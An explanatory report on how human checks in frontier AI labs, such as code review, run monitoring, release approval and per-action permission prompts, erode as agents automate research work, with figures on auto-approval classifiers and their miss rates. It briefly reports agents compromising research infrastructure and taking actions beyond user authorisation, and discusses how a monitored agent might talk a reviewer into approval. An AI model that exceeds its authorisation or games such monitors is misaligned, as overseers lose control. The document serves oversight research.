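# Which human safety checks disappear first as AI systems build AI infrastructure

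## The people who check an AI lab's work, and what counts as losing a check

A human check in AI development is a point where a person examines a piece of work and can stop or change it before it goes further. A programmer performs one when reading a colleague's code, as does an executive when deciding whether to release a model. The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, depend on these people, many of whom catch mistakes, sabotage and misbehaviour while doing some other job. Since 2025, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have handed more and more of that work to AI, which now writes most of their code. When a person stops doing a job, the problems they used to notice along the way may be missed unless someone or something else catches them.

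### From a research idea to a released model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into six stages that overlap and repeat: collecting and cleaning data, pre-training, post-training, building the model into a usable system, release, and monitoring after release. Outsiders know little about how companies carry out these stages for the most advanced models, and least about models used only internally, so any account of who checks what has to rely on the companies' own documents and a few unusually open projects.

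Before any work begins, someone chooses what to try. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides the work between research scientists and research engineers. The scientists propose hypotheses, design experiments, interpret odd results and allocate computing power. The engineers write the code, keep experiments from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Whoever allocates the computing power can stop a project by giving it none. According to *Research acceleration*, OpenAI's September 2026 account of how its researchers use AI, people at the company still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

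An idea that survives becomes code, which programmers keep in a shared repository. Anyone who wants to change that code opens a pull request, a proposed change that others can read line by line. Merging the pull request makes it part of the version everyone uses. In code review, someone other than the author reads the change before it is merged. GitHub, a widely used site for hosting code, lets a repository require a set number of approvals from people with permission to change the code, and authors cannot approve their own work (*Approving a pull request with required reviews*). Under such a rule, one reviewer who requests changes can hold up the merge.

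Developers and data workers collect the training data, filter out harmful or duplicate material and label examples, and they can throw out anything that looks wrong. Some faults go unnoticed until much later. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, trained a small model called SmolLM3. Staff regularly chatted with unfinished versions of the model, which led them to discover that a bug in the data-processing code had deleted every system message (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) from the training data.

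Pre-training, in which a model learns general patterns from enormous amounts of text and other data, takes weeks or months and can occupy hundreds of thousands of chips at a frontier company. SmolLM3 was a much smaller project, using 384 chips for nearly a month, but it gives the clearest public picture of what watching a run involves. The team planned to train on 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of words. At about 1 trillion, they compared the model with its smaller predecessor at the same point in training and found that the new one was doing worse, even though the loss curve, which tracks the model's prediction errors and is the obvious thing to watch, looked fine. To find the cause, they trained a smaller model twice, once with its weights split between chips and once without, and the split version did worse. A bug had started the separate parts from the same random numbers. The engineers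 fixed it within a day of noticing the gap and restarted the run from the beginning. The check worked because the team had kept records of the older model, expected the new one to do at least as well, and was free to discard a trillion tokens of training.

During post-training, developers refine the model by alternating between training and testing. They often use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Formal safety testing comes before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines automated evaluations with other evidence, including red-teaming, in which human experts try to make the model misbehave to find its weaknesses. The testers supply findings, but more senior people hold the power to stop a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reviews the safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness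 Framework*, the group can advise approving deployment, running more tests or strengthening protections. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership may accept or reject that advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on risk reports and on the development and deployment plans that depend on them. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in the company's governance. The board and the Trust must explicitly approve the decision only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk that other developers' models already pose.

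Once a model is in use, the people who monitor it and respond to incidents do the checking. They can halt a lot of work. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy.

### What it means for AI to build its own infrastructure

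An agent is an AI model that uses tools to take actions over many steps, such as editing files or running programs. AI infrastructure is the code, data pipelines, computing clusters, test suites and monitoring tools that people use to build and run models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how agents came to work on this infrastructure at one company. Until 2025, staff copied short pieces of code from a chatbot. Agents then began to edit whole files, and by 2026 they were running code themselves and delegating hours of work to other agents.

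When AI builds its own infrastructure, current models write and repair the systems that will train, test and monitor future models. One lab employee at the workshop behind the report by Toner and colleagues had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks on which future models practise, far more than he could have made alone. Anthropic says the remaining gap between this and a model designing its successor unaided is judgement, since people are still better at choosing goals, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

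Automation can involve three changes that are often discussed as one but can happen separately. A company automates a task when an agent writes the pull request that an engineer would have written, though the reviewer may still read it as before. The company automates the check when another model looks for defects in the pull request, as an automated reviewer now does for proposed changes at Anthropic. It removes a person's power to stop the work when it changes the rules so that nobody's objection can block the merge.

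On GitHub, a reviewer does not always have the power to block a change. GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, can review and approve a pull request, but its approval does not count towards the required number, so a team can add an AI check and leave every human veto in place. A team can also remove the human veto while people continue to review changes. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes how administrators can switch required reviews on or off and let pull requests merge automatically once they meet the remaining conditions. By default, the restrictions do not apply to administrators. Where no rule requires a review, a request for changes is "purely informational", so a change can be merged even if someone has read every line and objected.

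Measures of automation can blur the same distinction. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) rates tasks in AI research from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where it works with little or no human involvement. At level 2, a person mostly drives the work and reviews everything. At level 4, the AI does most of the work and a person supervises and approves the result. The scale suits its purpose of tracking how much research AI can do, but a task could score 4 whether the person studies each result for an hour or clicks "approve" after a glance.

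### Five states of a check

A check can therefore weaken a lot before the person doing it leaves. The five states below are a working classification, not an established scale. A real check may fall between two of them or move back and forth.

One invented example illustrates all five. An agent proposes a sixty-line change to the program that copies agents' activity logs into a monitoring system. The change saves storage space, but one line discards any log above a certain length, so the monitoring system would no longer receive logs of the longest sessions, in which agents work unattended for hours. The automatic tests pass because none of them includes a long log.

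1. A person examines everything. The reviewer reads all sixty lines, asks what happens to long logs, and blocks the merge until the agent rewrites the faulty line.
2. A person examines a sample. The team reads one change in ten, picked at random. There is a 90 percent chance that nobody reads this one.
3. A person examines only what an automated system flags, an arrangement known as review by exception. The AI reviewer classes the change as routine storage work and raises no flag, so no person opens it.
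4. A person signs off without examination. The rules still require a human approval. An engineer with forty requests waiting reads the title, sees that the tests passed, and approves.
5. The person is absent. The repository requires no human approval, and the change merges as soon as the tests pass.

The order runs from most human examination to least, which is not always the order from safest to most dangerous. A good flagging system may catch far more known kinds of fault than a reader who sees a tenth of the changes, but sampling can also catch faults that nobody foresaw. If agents keep repeating one mistake and readers recognise it whenever they see it, the chance of catching it at least once in *n* faulty changes is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which passes 90 percent at the 22nd. Sampling helps much less with a mistake that does its damage the first time.

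Signing off without examination is the hardest state to detect from outside, because the repository's history would show the same named approval whether the engineer spent an hour on the change or four seconds. A missing approval rule is easier to detect, since anyone with access can look up the settings. But an engineer who signs off on changes unread can still block them and could start reading again tomorrow, while a rule that has been removed must first be restored.

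### Oversight needed and oversight achieved

The five states describe a single check. For AI development as a whole, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a set of definitions alongside their proposed metrics. A person or organisation has oversight of the process to the extent that it understands what is going on and exercises informed control over it, for example by reviewing AI-generated work for errors. Oversight demand is how much of this the process needs. Oversight capacity is the ability to provide it, which takes in expertise, staff time and monitoring tools. Oversight achieved is how much actually happens, and the oversight gap is the difference between demand and achievement:

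oversight gap = oversight demand − oversight achieved

The formula omits capacity because an organisation can have the means to oversee its work but not use them, through negligence or to save money.

Automation can increase the demand for oversight. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions per day than people do, they may make more errors, and each decision may carry higher stakes if progress speeds up. Demand could also fall if AI systems become less error-prone than the people they replace. Automation can likewise raise or lower the capacity for oversight. Agents leave extensive logs, can be monitored constantly, which human staff would not tolerate, and free researchers from routine work. But a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people to oversee the agents, and those who remain may lose the detailed knowledge of the code that lets them spot faults.

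Suppose a team merges 100 changes a week that need a human reader, could read 120, and reads all 100, so the gap is zero. Agents then raise the number to 400, while better tools and freed-up time raise the team's capacity to 400. If the engineers spend most of that time on new features and read only 150 changes, the gap is 250, although they could have closed it. Chan and colleagues likewise note that researchers may spend freed time on making models more capable. In a forecast from a July 2025 workshop, Toner and colleagues expect human oversight to decline in practice, because automated research is likely to produce less that people can readily understand and competition leaves less time to review it. People disagree about how much oversight AI development needs, so it is easier to track changes in the gap than to measure its size. Chan and colleagues therefore consider only changes in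 the demand for oversight.

### Two meanings of "first"

The work that AI takes over first won't necessarily be the first to lose its human check. AI took over writing code early, but a rule that a person must approve each change can last for years afterward, though under strain. Anthropic expects its engineers to stop writing code and only review it, and says human review will become the bottleneck if they can't review as fast as its model Claude writes. Whether the check survives at a company in that position depends on whether it chooses to merge more slowly, let AI do some of the reading, or relax the rule.

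In other roles the task is itself the check, so the two orders are the same. The job that Epoch AI calls "monitoring runs" is to watch training and tests in progress and catch problems as they emerge. If an agent takes over that job, no separate human check remains unless someone checks the agent's monitoring. The same holds for grading. Labs now use AI judges, which are models that evaluate other models' output, on a massive scale to filter training data and grade answers. Toner and colleagues describe this as work that once required human judgement.

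A check can also disappear while people still do the task, as when overworked colleagues approve one another's code without reading it. Other checks are informal. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where researchers brought experiments that would not run. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents became good at this kind of troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. OpenAI presents this as the easing of a bottleneck, which it probably is, but the sessions also had a second person look at a broken experiment, and that person might have noticed other problems. Ending the sessions changed no approval rule, so the loss would not show up in a list of the company's formal checks.

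## What task lists and usage figures say about which work is automated

Economists who study automation usually break an occupation into tasks and ask which of them a machine can do. For the United States, they use O\*NET, a Department of Labor database that lists the tasks and skills involved in about 1,000 occupations. In a typical study, researchers rate each task by whether AI can do it or speed it up, then combine the ratings into a score for the occupation. If AI could do four of a bookkeeper's ten equally important tasks, the occupation would score 40 percent. Much of the research covered in the O\*NET Center's *AI Impact Review* uses the database's occupations and data in this way.

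The database covers checking as well as production. *The O\*NET Work-Activity Taxonomy for Knowledge Work Agents* sorts the database's task statements into 18 activities, including inspection, which means comparing the current state of something with rules, standards or specifications. Inspection accounts for 963 statements and analysis for 1,732. These counts don't measure how many people do the work or for how long, but a list this detailed at least makes it possible to track the people who check work separately from those who produce it.

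O\*NET is much too coarse to show which parts of AI research are automated. The closest occupation is "Computer and Information Research Scientists", which has 15 tasks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that follows trends in AI, points to the first: "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software." This would include designing a training method, repairing a crashed cluster and reading a colleague's code. If AI took over reading code while people kept designing training methods, nobody could tell from a rating of that task.

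### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

In June 2026 Epoch AI proposed a replacement that covers only AI research and development. Its staff reviewed earlier literature, brainstormed, and arrived at over sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle:

- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to allocate resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
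- Run training and evaluations, look after the hardware, and serve models to users.
- Analyse experiments, models, deployments and outside work.
- Communicate findings, feedback, status and decisions.

Each category has subcategories. "Run", for example, divides into monitoring runs, operating the hardware, and keeping the service that answers users' requests stable. Epoch AI considered organising the list by stage of training instead, but tasks such as writing experiment code would then have appeared several times.

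When the staff were unsure how finely to divide a task, they split it if AI might plausibly take over its parts at very different times. They also divided work more finely when it depends on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will be good at that. The same rule is a reason to list a check separately from the work it covers, since agents might be able to write a change years before anyone trusts them to approve one.

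Epoch AI then rated how far current AI automates each task. The right-hand column of the scale describes what a person still has to do.

| Level | What AI does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, not used | Nothing | All of the work |
| 1, marginal | Helps occasionally with lookups, brainstorming or polishing text | Works much as before |
| 2, assists | Speeds up or improves parts of the task | Mostly drives the work and reviews everything |
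| 3, collaborates | Does large pieces under close direction | Makes the decisions and joins the pieces together |
| 4, leads | Completes most of the task from a high-level request | Supervises, corrects course and approves the output |
| 5, autonomous | Does the task from end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch AI designed the scale to track automation, but a higher score is also some evidence of weaker human checking. Only level 2 is defined as having a person review everything. At level 3, people still handle each piece as they combine the work, which gives them a chance to notice a fault. Level 4 requires a person's approval, and level 5 may not require anyone. The score does not record how carefully anyone read the result.

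### Four tasks on the scale

A hypothetical change to the program that feeds text into a training run could be rated at different levels. At level 2, an engineer writes the change, using an agent's suggestion for reading files faster, and checks every line. At level 4, the engineer asks for a program that runs twice as fast and approves a finished pull request an hour later. At level 5, the agent notices that the program is slow and replaces it on its own. These ratings cover only the writing. A colleague's review of the change would have its own rating, which could stay at 1 after the writing had reached 5.

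Full review can end when a dataset becomes too large for people to read. Suppose a team needs 200,000 practice conversations. At level 2, staff select and edit them with AI's help, so somebody has read each one. At level 4, an agent generates the whole set overnight, and the person who approves it has read perhaps a hundred. Reading all of them at a minute each would take one person more than 400 eight-hour days. The team can work at the new speed only by checking a small sample, so full review ends without anyone deciding to end it.

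Monitoring a training run is itself a check, so the rating applies to the check. An engineer at level 2 watches the charts and asks an AI model to explain an unfamiliar error. At level 4, an agent watches through the night, restarts the run after a crash and leaves a report for the engineer to approve in the morning. The engineer sees only what the agent included in the report. In the SmolLM3 run, the loss curve looked normal despite the fault, so an agent told to watch that curve would have had nothing to report.

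A decision about whether to release a model can move up most of the scale without changing who holds the veto. At level 2, AI summarises the test results, and executives also read the reports behind the summary. At level 4, AI weighs the results and recommends release, and the executive who approves it may know only the evidence that the AI selected.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI use the scheme

Two companies have applied parts of Epoch AI's work to themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the public should be able to follow how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee agents' actions, and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic measures the first on the 0 to 5 scale. By August 2026 Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in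 February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the measurements. Claude at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work, but worked fully autonomously on none of the tasks Anthropic measured.

To get these figures, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 entries, with 378 in the most detailed layer. Claude then investigated how people did each kind of task and how much AI took part, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels.

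The published shares don't show how much of the work received a full human review. On a strict reading of the rubric, if more than 90 percent of the work was at level 3 or above, less than a tenth was at the levels where a person does the work or reviews all of AI's contribution. But a level 3 task can still receive a full review. Anthropic reports its oversight of agents separately, which would be unnecessary if the automation level already captured it. A sample drawn from written records may also miss informal checks, since an engineer who glances at a chart and sees nothing wrong doesn't usually write a message about it.

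OpenAI sorts the tokens that its researchers' coding agents produce into Epoch AI's categories of work, without using Epoch's levels. In January 2026, code for research and infrastructure was the largest category. According to OpenAI's September account, every category had grown by August, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total.

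By mid-August the median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and those at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than people had worked. By mid-August the research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) converts this to 24.8 hours of agent runtime for each person's eight-hour day. Because agents run in parallel and start other agents, the figure doesn't mean that a researcher gets three extra days of research done.

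A person who spent the whole working day watching agents could see about a third of the agents' runtime live. People can review more than that afterward, because they can read a record faster than an agent produces it and much of an agent's activity may need no attention. But for most of these hours, people can no longer watch the work as it happens, as they did when they were doing it themselves.

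OpenAI also measured how often agents succeed at researchers' tasks. It grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably need for them, used an AI classifier to judge them, and counted only those whose outcome it could establish. Success rates generally rose between January and July in several of the groups. Over the latest six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group. Researchers were evidently still paying attention to much of the longer work, but OpenAI doesn't distinguish interventions that caught a dangerous mistake from those that provided a missing file name.

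### The length of tasks that AI can complete

OpenAI's grouping by human working time resembles a measure developed by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models. METR asks skilled people to do a set of tasks, records how long they take, and then gives the same tasks to a model. Longer tasks are usually harder for the model. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the model's time horizon. One way to write the curve is

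chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the time horizon, and *b* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. METR later found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, a result Anthropic cites as evidence of how quickly agents have improved. That is about nineteen times as long, or a little over four doublings, in less than two years, compared with about two and a half years at the older rate. The comparison is rough because METR changed its set of tasks in between, and it described the newer model as close to the limit of what its tasks could measure. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are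 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), also reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure.

A model with a time horizon of 16 hours fails half the time on tasks of that length, so the figure doesn't mean that people can leave it alone for 16 hours. Someone or something still has to tell the failures from the successes. The 80 percent horizon, the length at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time, depends on *b*. It is a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, or 4 hours, if *b* is 1, and a sixteenth, or 1 hour, if *b* is 0.5. In a January discussion of the method's limits, METR (2026) warned that the 20, 50 and 80 percent horizons are not fully independent estimates, because the curve has only two adjustable numbers. Better performance on very long tasks can tilt the whole curve and lower the 80 percent horizon, even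 if the model has become no less reliable on short tasks.

METR's tasks also leave out much of what researchers do. Epoch AI contrasts fine-tuning a small model, which fits easily into a test, with coordinating five projects at once across a million lines of code and without a clear criterion for success. Human checks are least necessary where an automatic test can mark the answer right or wrong, and benchmarks tend to contain such tasks.

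A time horizon does not convert directly into a gain in speed. METR notes that the conversion requires knowing how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand, which would take detailed usage logs or screen recordings. The time spent checking makes a large difference. Suppose an engineer spends an hour instructing an agent on a task that would take eight hours by hand, does other work while the agent runs, and then spends an hour checking the result. The engineer has done eight hours' work in two, a fourfold gain. Without the check, the gain would be eightfold. A company that measured only speed would therefore count the loss of the check as an improvement.

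### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has also tried to measure how automation affects the pace of progress at one company, Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR, which took no payment, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

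The main evidence that METR could publish is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Scores for Anthropic's models grew 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the recent rise, or that the company might tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

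METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 percent. If the rate of progress rose from 1 to 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not contributed, but thought that something else besides AI probably had in late 2025.

These estimates cover the whole company. METR published no figures for separate stages of training, so its report can't be used to rank the jobs that AI has taken over. METR did find that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". That fits Anthropic's own finding that no measured task had reached level 5.

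METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. The redactions included details of bottlenecks, which might have helped show where the work still depends on people. Bot Mutiny also reports that, midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it split computing power between safety and making models more capable.

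The uncertainty matters for Anthropic's safeguards. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low. But METR thought those models might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### From automated work to lost checks

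OpenAI's token counts suggest an order in which work is being automated. Code came first, technical help and run monitoring grew notably during 2026, and automation of high-level planning has barely started. It doesn't follow that human checks on code are disappearing first or that human control over planning is secure.

A token count measures how much an agent writes, but an important decision can be very short. An agent might write a million tokens of experiment code and then one sentence recommending that the company scale up the third experiment. Even if the company always followed such advice, planning would make up a tiny share of the tokens. OpenAI's statement that people still set its priorities is therefore better evidence of human control than the small share of planning tokens.

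The amount of code agents write doesn't show how much of it people review. Ten times as much agent-written code could come with ten times as much human review, the same amount spread more thinly, or none. The intervention figures are better evidence of review, since a person who steps in must have been looking. But if the share of long tasks with an intervention fell from half to a tenth next year, agents might have improved, or researchers might have stopped looking. To tell which, OpenAI would need to know how often people examined an agent's work and found nothing to correct. Its success rates also leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include many where a second opinion would have been most useful.

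Ratings describe what people do more closely, but they depend on judgement. Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective" and invites corrections. People are also unreliable judges of how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents reported a median threefold increase in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold increase in the value of their work, and METR had tentative reasons to doubt that even these gains were so large. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a survey of the company's staff offered little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because its sample and question wording were inadequate.

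Anthropic's index uses Claude's judgments of the work instead of staff opinion, but Claude can misclassify tasks. If Claude led 20 percent of tasks, and the classifier missed a tenth of those and wrongly added a tenth of the rest, the measured share would be 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80, or 26 percent. A classifier that wrongly added a tenth of the other tasks would have reported about 10 percent in February. Anthropic reported less than 1 percent, so this particular error is unlikely if the company used the same method for both months. Mistakes may have become more common since then, though, as more tasks moved close to the line between collaborating and leading. The rise is therefore more trustworthy than the exact level. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor these figures, which would help if they drew their own sample of tasks and rated it by hand.

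Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of the trend, in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and may come close to automating it fully by the end of that year. Even if those dates proved right, the overall figure would not show which tasks were automated last. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottlenecks. If those tasks include checks, the people who do them will face more pressure to hurry as the rest of the work speeds up.

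Run monitoring is the only category in OpenAI's data where the work is itself a check, so its growth bears directly on which human checks disappear first. Agents now do more of this monitoring than they did in January, but the token counts combine two kinds. Some of it probably replaces an engineer who used to watch the charts. Some must be monitoring that nobody did before, such as following dozens of small experiments overnight, which adds a check where none existed.

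## Approving an agent's actions one by one

A coding agent runs commands on a computer, and a permission prompt lets a person stop a command before it runs. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The agent concludes that the disk is full and proposes a command to delete old checkpoints, which are saved copies of a partly trained model. The program shows the engineer the command and waits for an answer. If the engineer allows it, the command deletes the files immediately and the agent continues. If the engineer refuses, the agent has to find another way.

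Reviewing the finished code can't replace reviewing actions, because many actions never show up in the code. The pull request that fixes the crash wouldn't show that the agent had deleted the checkpoints or opened a password file. People who are careful with code also don't always take the same care with actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67 percent did, a difference that could easily be chance.

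### From single approvals to standing permission

Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes the settings in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Manual mode requires the user's approval for most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Users who tire of these prompts can reduce them. One setting lets the agent edit files in the project folder freely but still requires approval for most commands. Allow rules pre-approve specific commands, such as the one that runs the project's tests. Bypass mode switches off nearly all prompts and safety checks.

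An allow rule can cover much more than its author intends. Permission to run any Python program, for example, covers almost everything a computer can do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written an allow rule by June 2026. Five percent allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had set similarly broad rules for the company's coding agent, Codex.

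People loosen the settings mostly because they get so many prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners, one of whom complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Of the 107 people who answered questions about permission requests in a follow-up survey, just under half said they read the requests carefully, a fifth said they approved them by default, and a third said they had become less careful over time.

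Even an attentive user may not be able to tell what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Some reports involved both. Because the sample contains only cases where agents damaged files, it can't show how often approval fails.

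### Whether experienced users are watching

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used millions of interactions, including complete Claude Code sessions, to study how people's habits change with experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40 percent. Interruptions also became more common with experience, from 5 percent of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

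Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Most turns stayed short, with a median of around 45 seconds.

Anthropic concludes that experienced users have moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. But an interruption shows only that the user was paying attention at that moment. During the 91 percent of turns that nobody interrupted, the user may have been following closely or not watching at all.

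The rise in interruptions from 5 to 9 percent of turns could have other causes. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. If their turns are also longer, the same attention per minute would produce more interruptions per turn. Auto-approval and interruption are also averaged separately, so the people who interrupt most may not be the ones who have stopped approving each action.

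Most interruptions seem to have little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent), then because Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much (17 percent). Wu and colleagues' survey of developers was more mixed. About 57 percent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. When asked why they intervened, 65 percent chose a misunderstood task or wrong direction, and 34 percent chose a risky or destructive command.

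Figures from Anthropic's staff complicate the monitoring explanation. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. As with OpenAI's intervention figures, the fall could mean that agents improved or that people paid less attention. The rise among other users is just as ambiguous. A better test would be to plant a harmful action in an auto-approved session and see whether anyone stops it.

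### A classifier in place of the person

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second AI model, the classifier, takes over the user's job of reviewing actions. By then users were accepting 93 percent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Actions that can't change anything, such as searching files, run without review. Edits inside the project folder, which people can inspect and undo later, also run without review. Most other actions go to the classifier, although narrow rules that allow specific actions still apply.

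The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, it reasons through the case before deciding again. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, because the agent might talk it into a bad decision. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to the person.

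Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then the whole system:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions wrongly blocked, from 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions beyond what the user had authorised that the classifier missed, from 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data that the classifier missed, from 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

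The second stage spares users many needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Because the estimate rests on only 52 real cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as permission. In later tests with synthetic attacks by the safety lab Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the system.

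OpenAI released its equivalent, Auto-review, in April. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and must ask before doing anything outside it. Auto-review sends those requests to another agent. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of the seven, so a person heard about three. Trębacz and colleagues found that the reviewer caught 90.3 percent of synthetic cases in which agents exceeded their instructions.

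OpenAI's *Auto-review* accurately calls the change "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the sandbox keeps the same limits. But this check depends on who the reviewer is. It has moved to review by exception, and very few actions reach a person.

The change has gone furthest inside the companies that build the models. By the end of April, Auto-review sessions accounted for most of the tokens used in Codex's desktop app at OpenAI, and by August auto mode was the default for all Claude Code use at Anthropic. Anthropic made it the default for several groups of customers on 14 August. By 12 November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan.

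### How much protection the prompts gave

By August, users were approving 97 percent of prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness. If two commands in a thousand are dangerous, a user who refuses only those two approves 99.8 percent, while one who refuses thirty harmless commands and allows both dangerous ones approves 97 percent.

To measure how often people miss dangerous commands, Anthropic had 1,053 paid professional testers work on a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring. They refused the command 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

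Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers blocked six that auto mode allowed. Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. Agents do more without prompts and so have more chances to do harm, but on these figures they would have to attempt nearly eight times as many dangerous commands before auto mode let through as many as the testers did.

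The testers had less reason to be careful than engineers usually do, because nothing of their own was at stake in the test environment. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic sells the product and ran both comparisons, but the gap in the experiment is too large for a moderate bias to explain.

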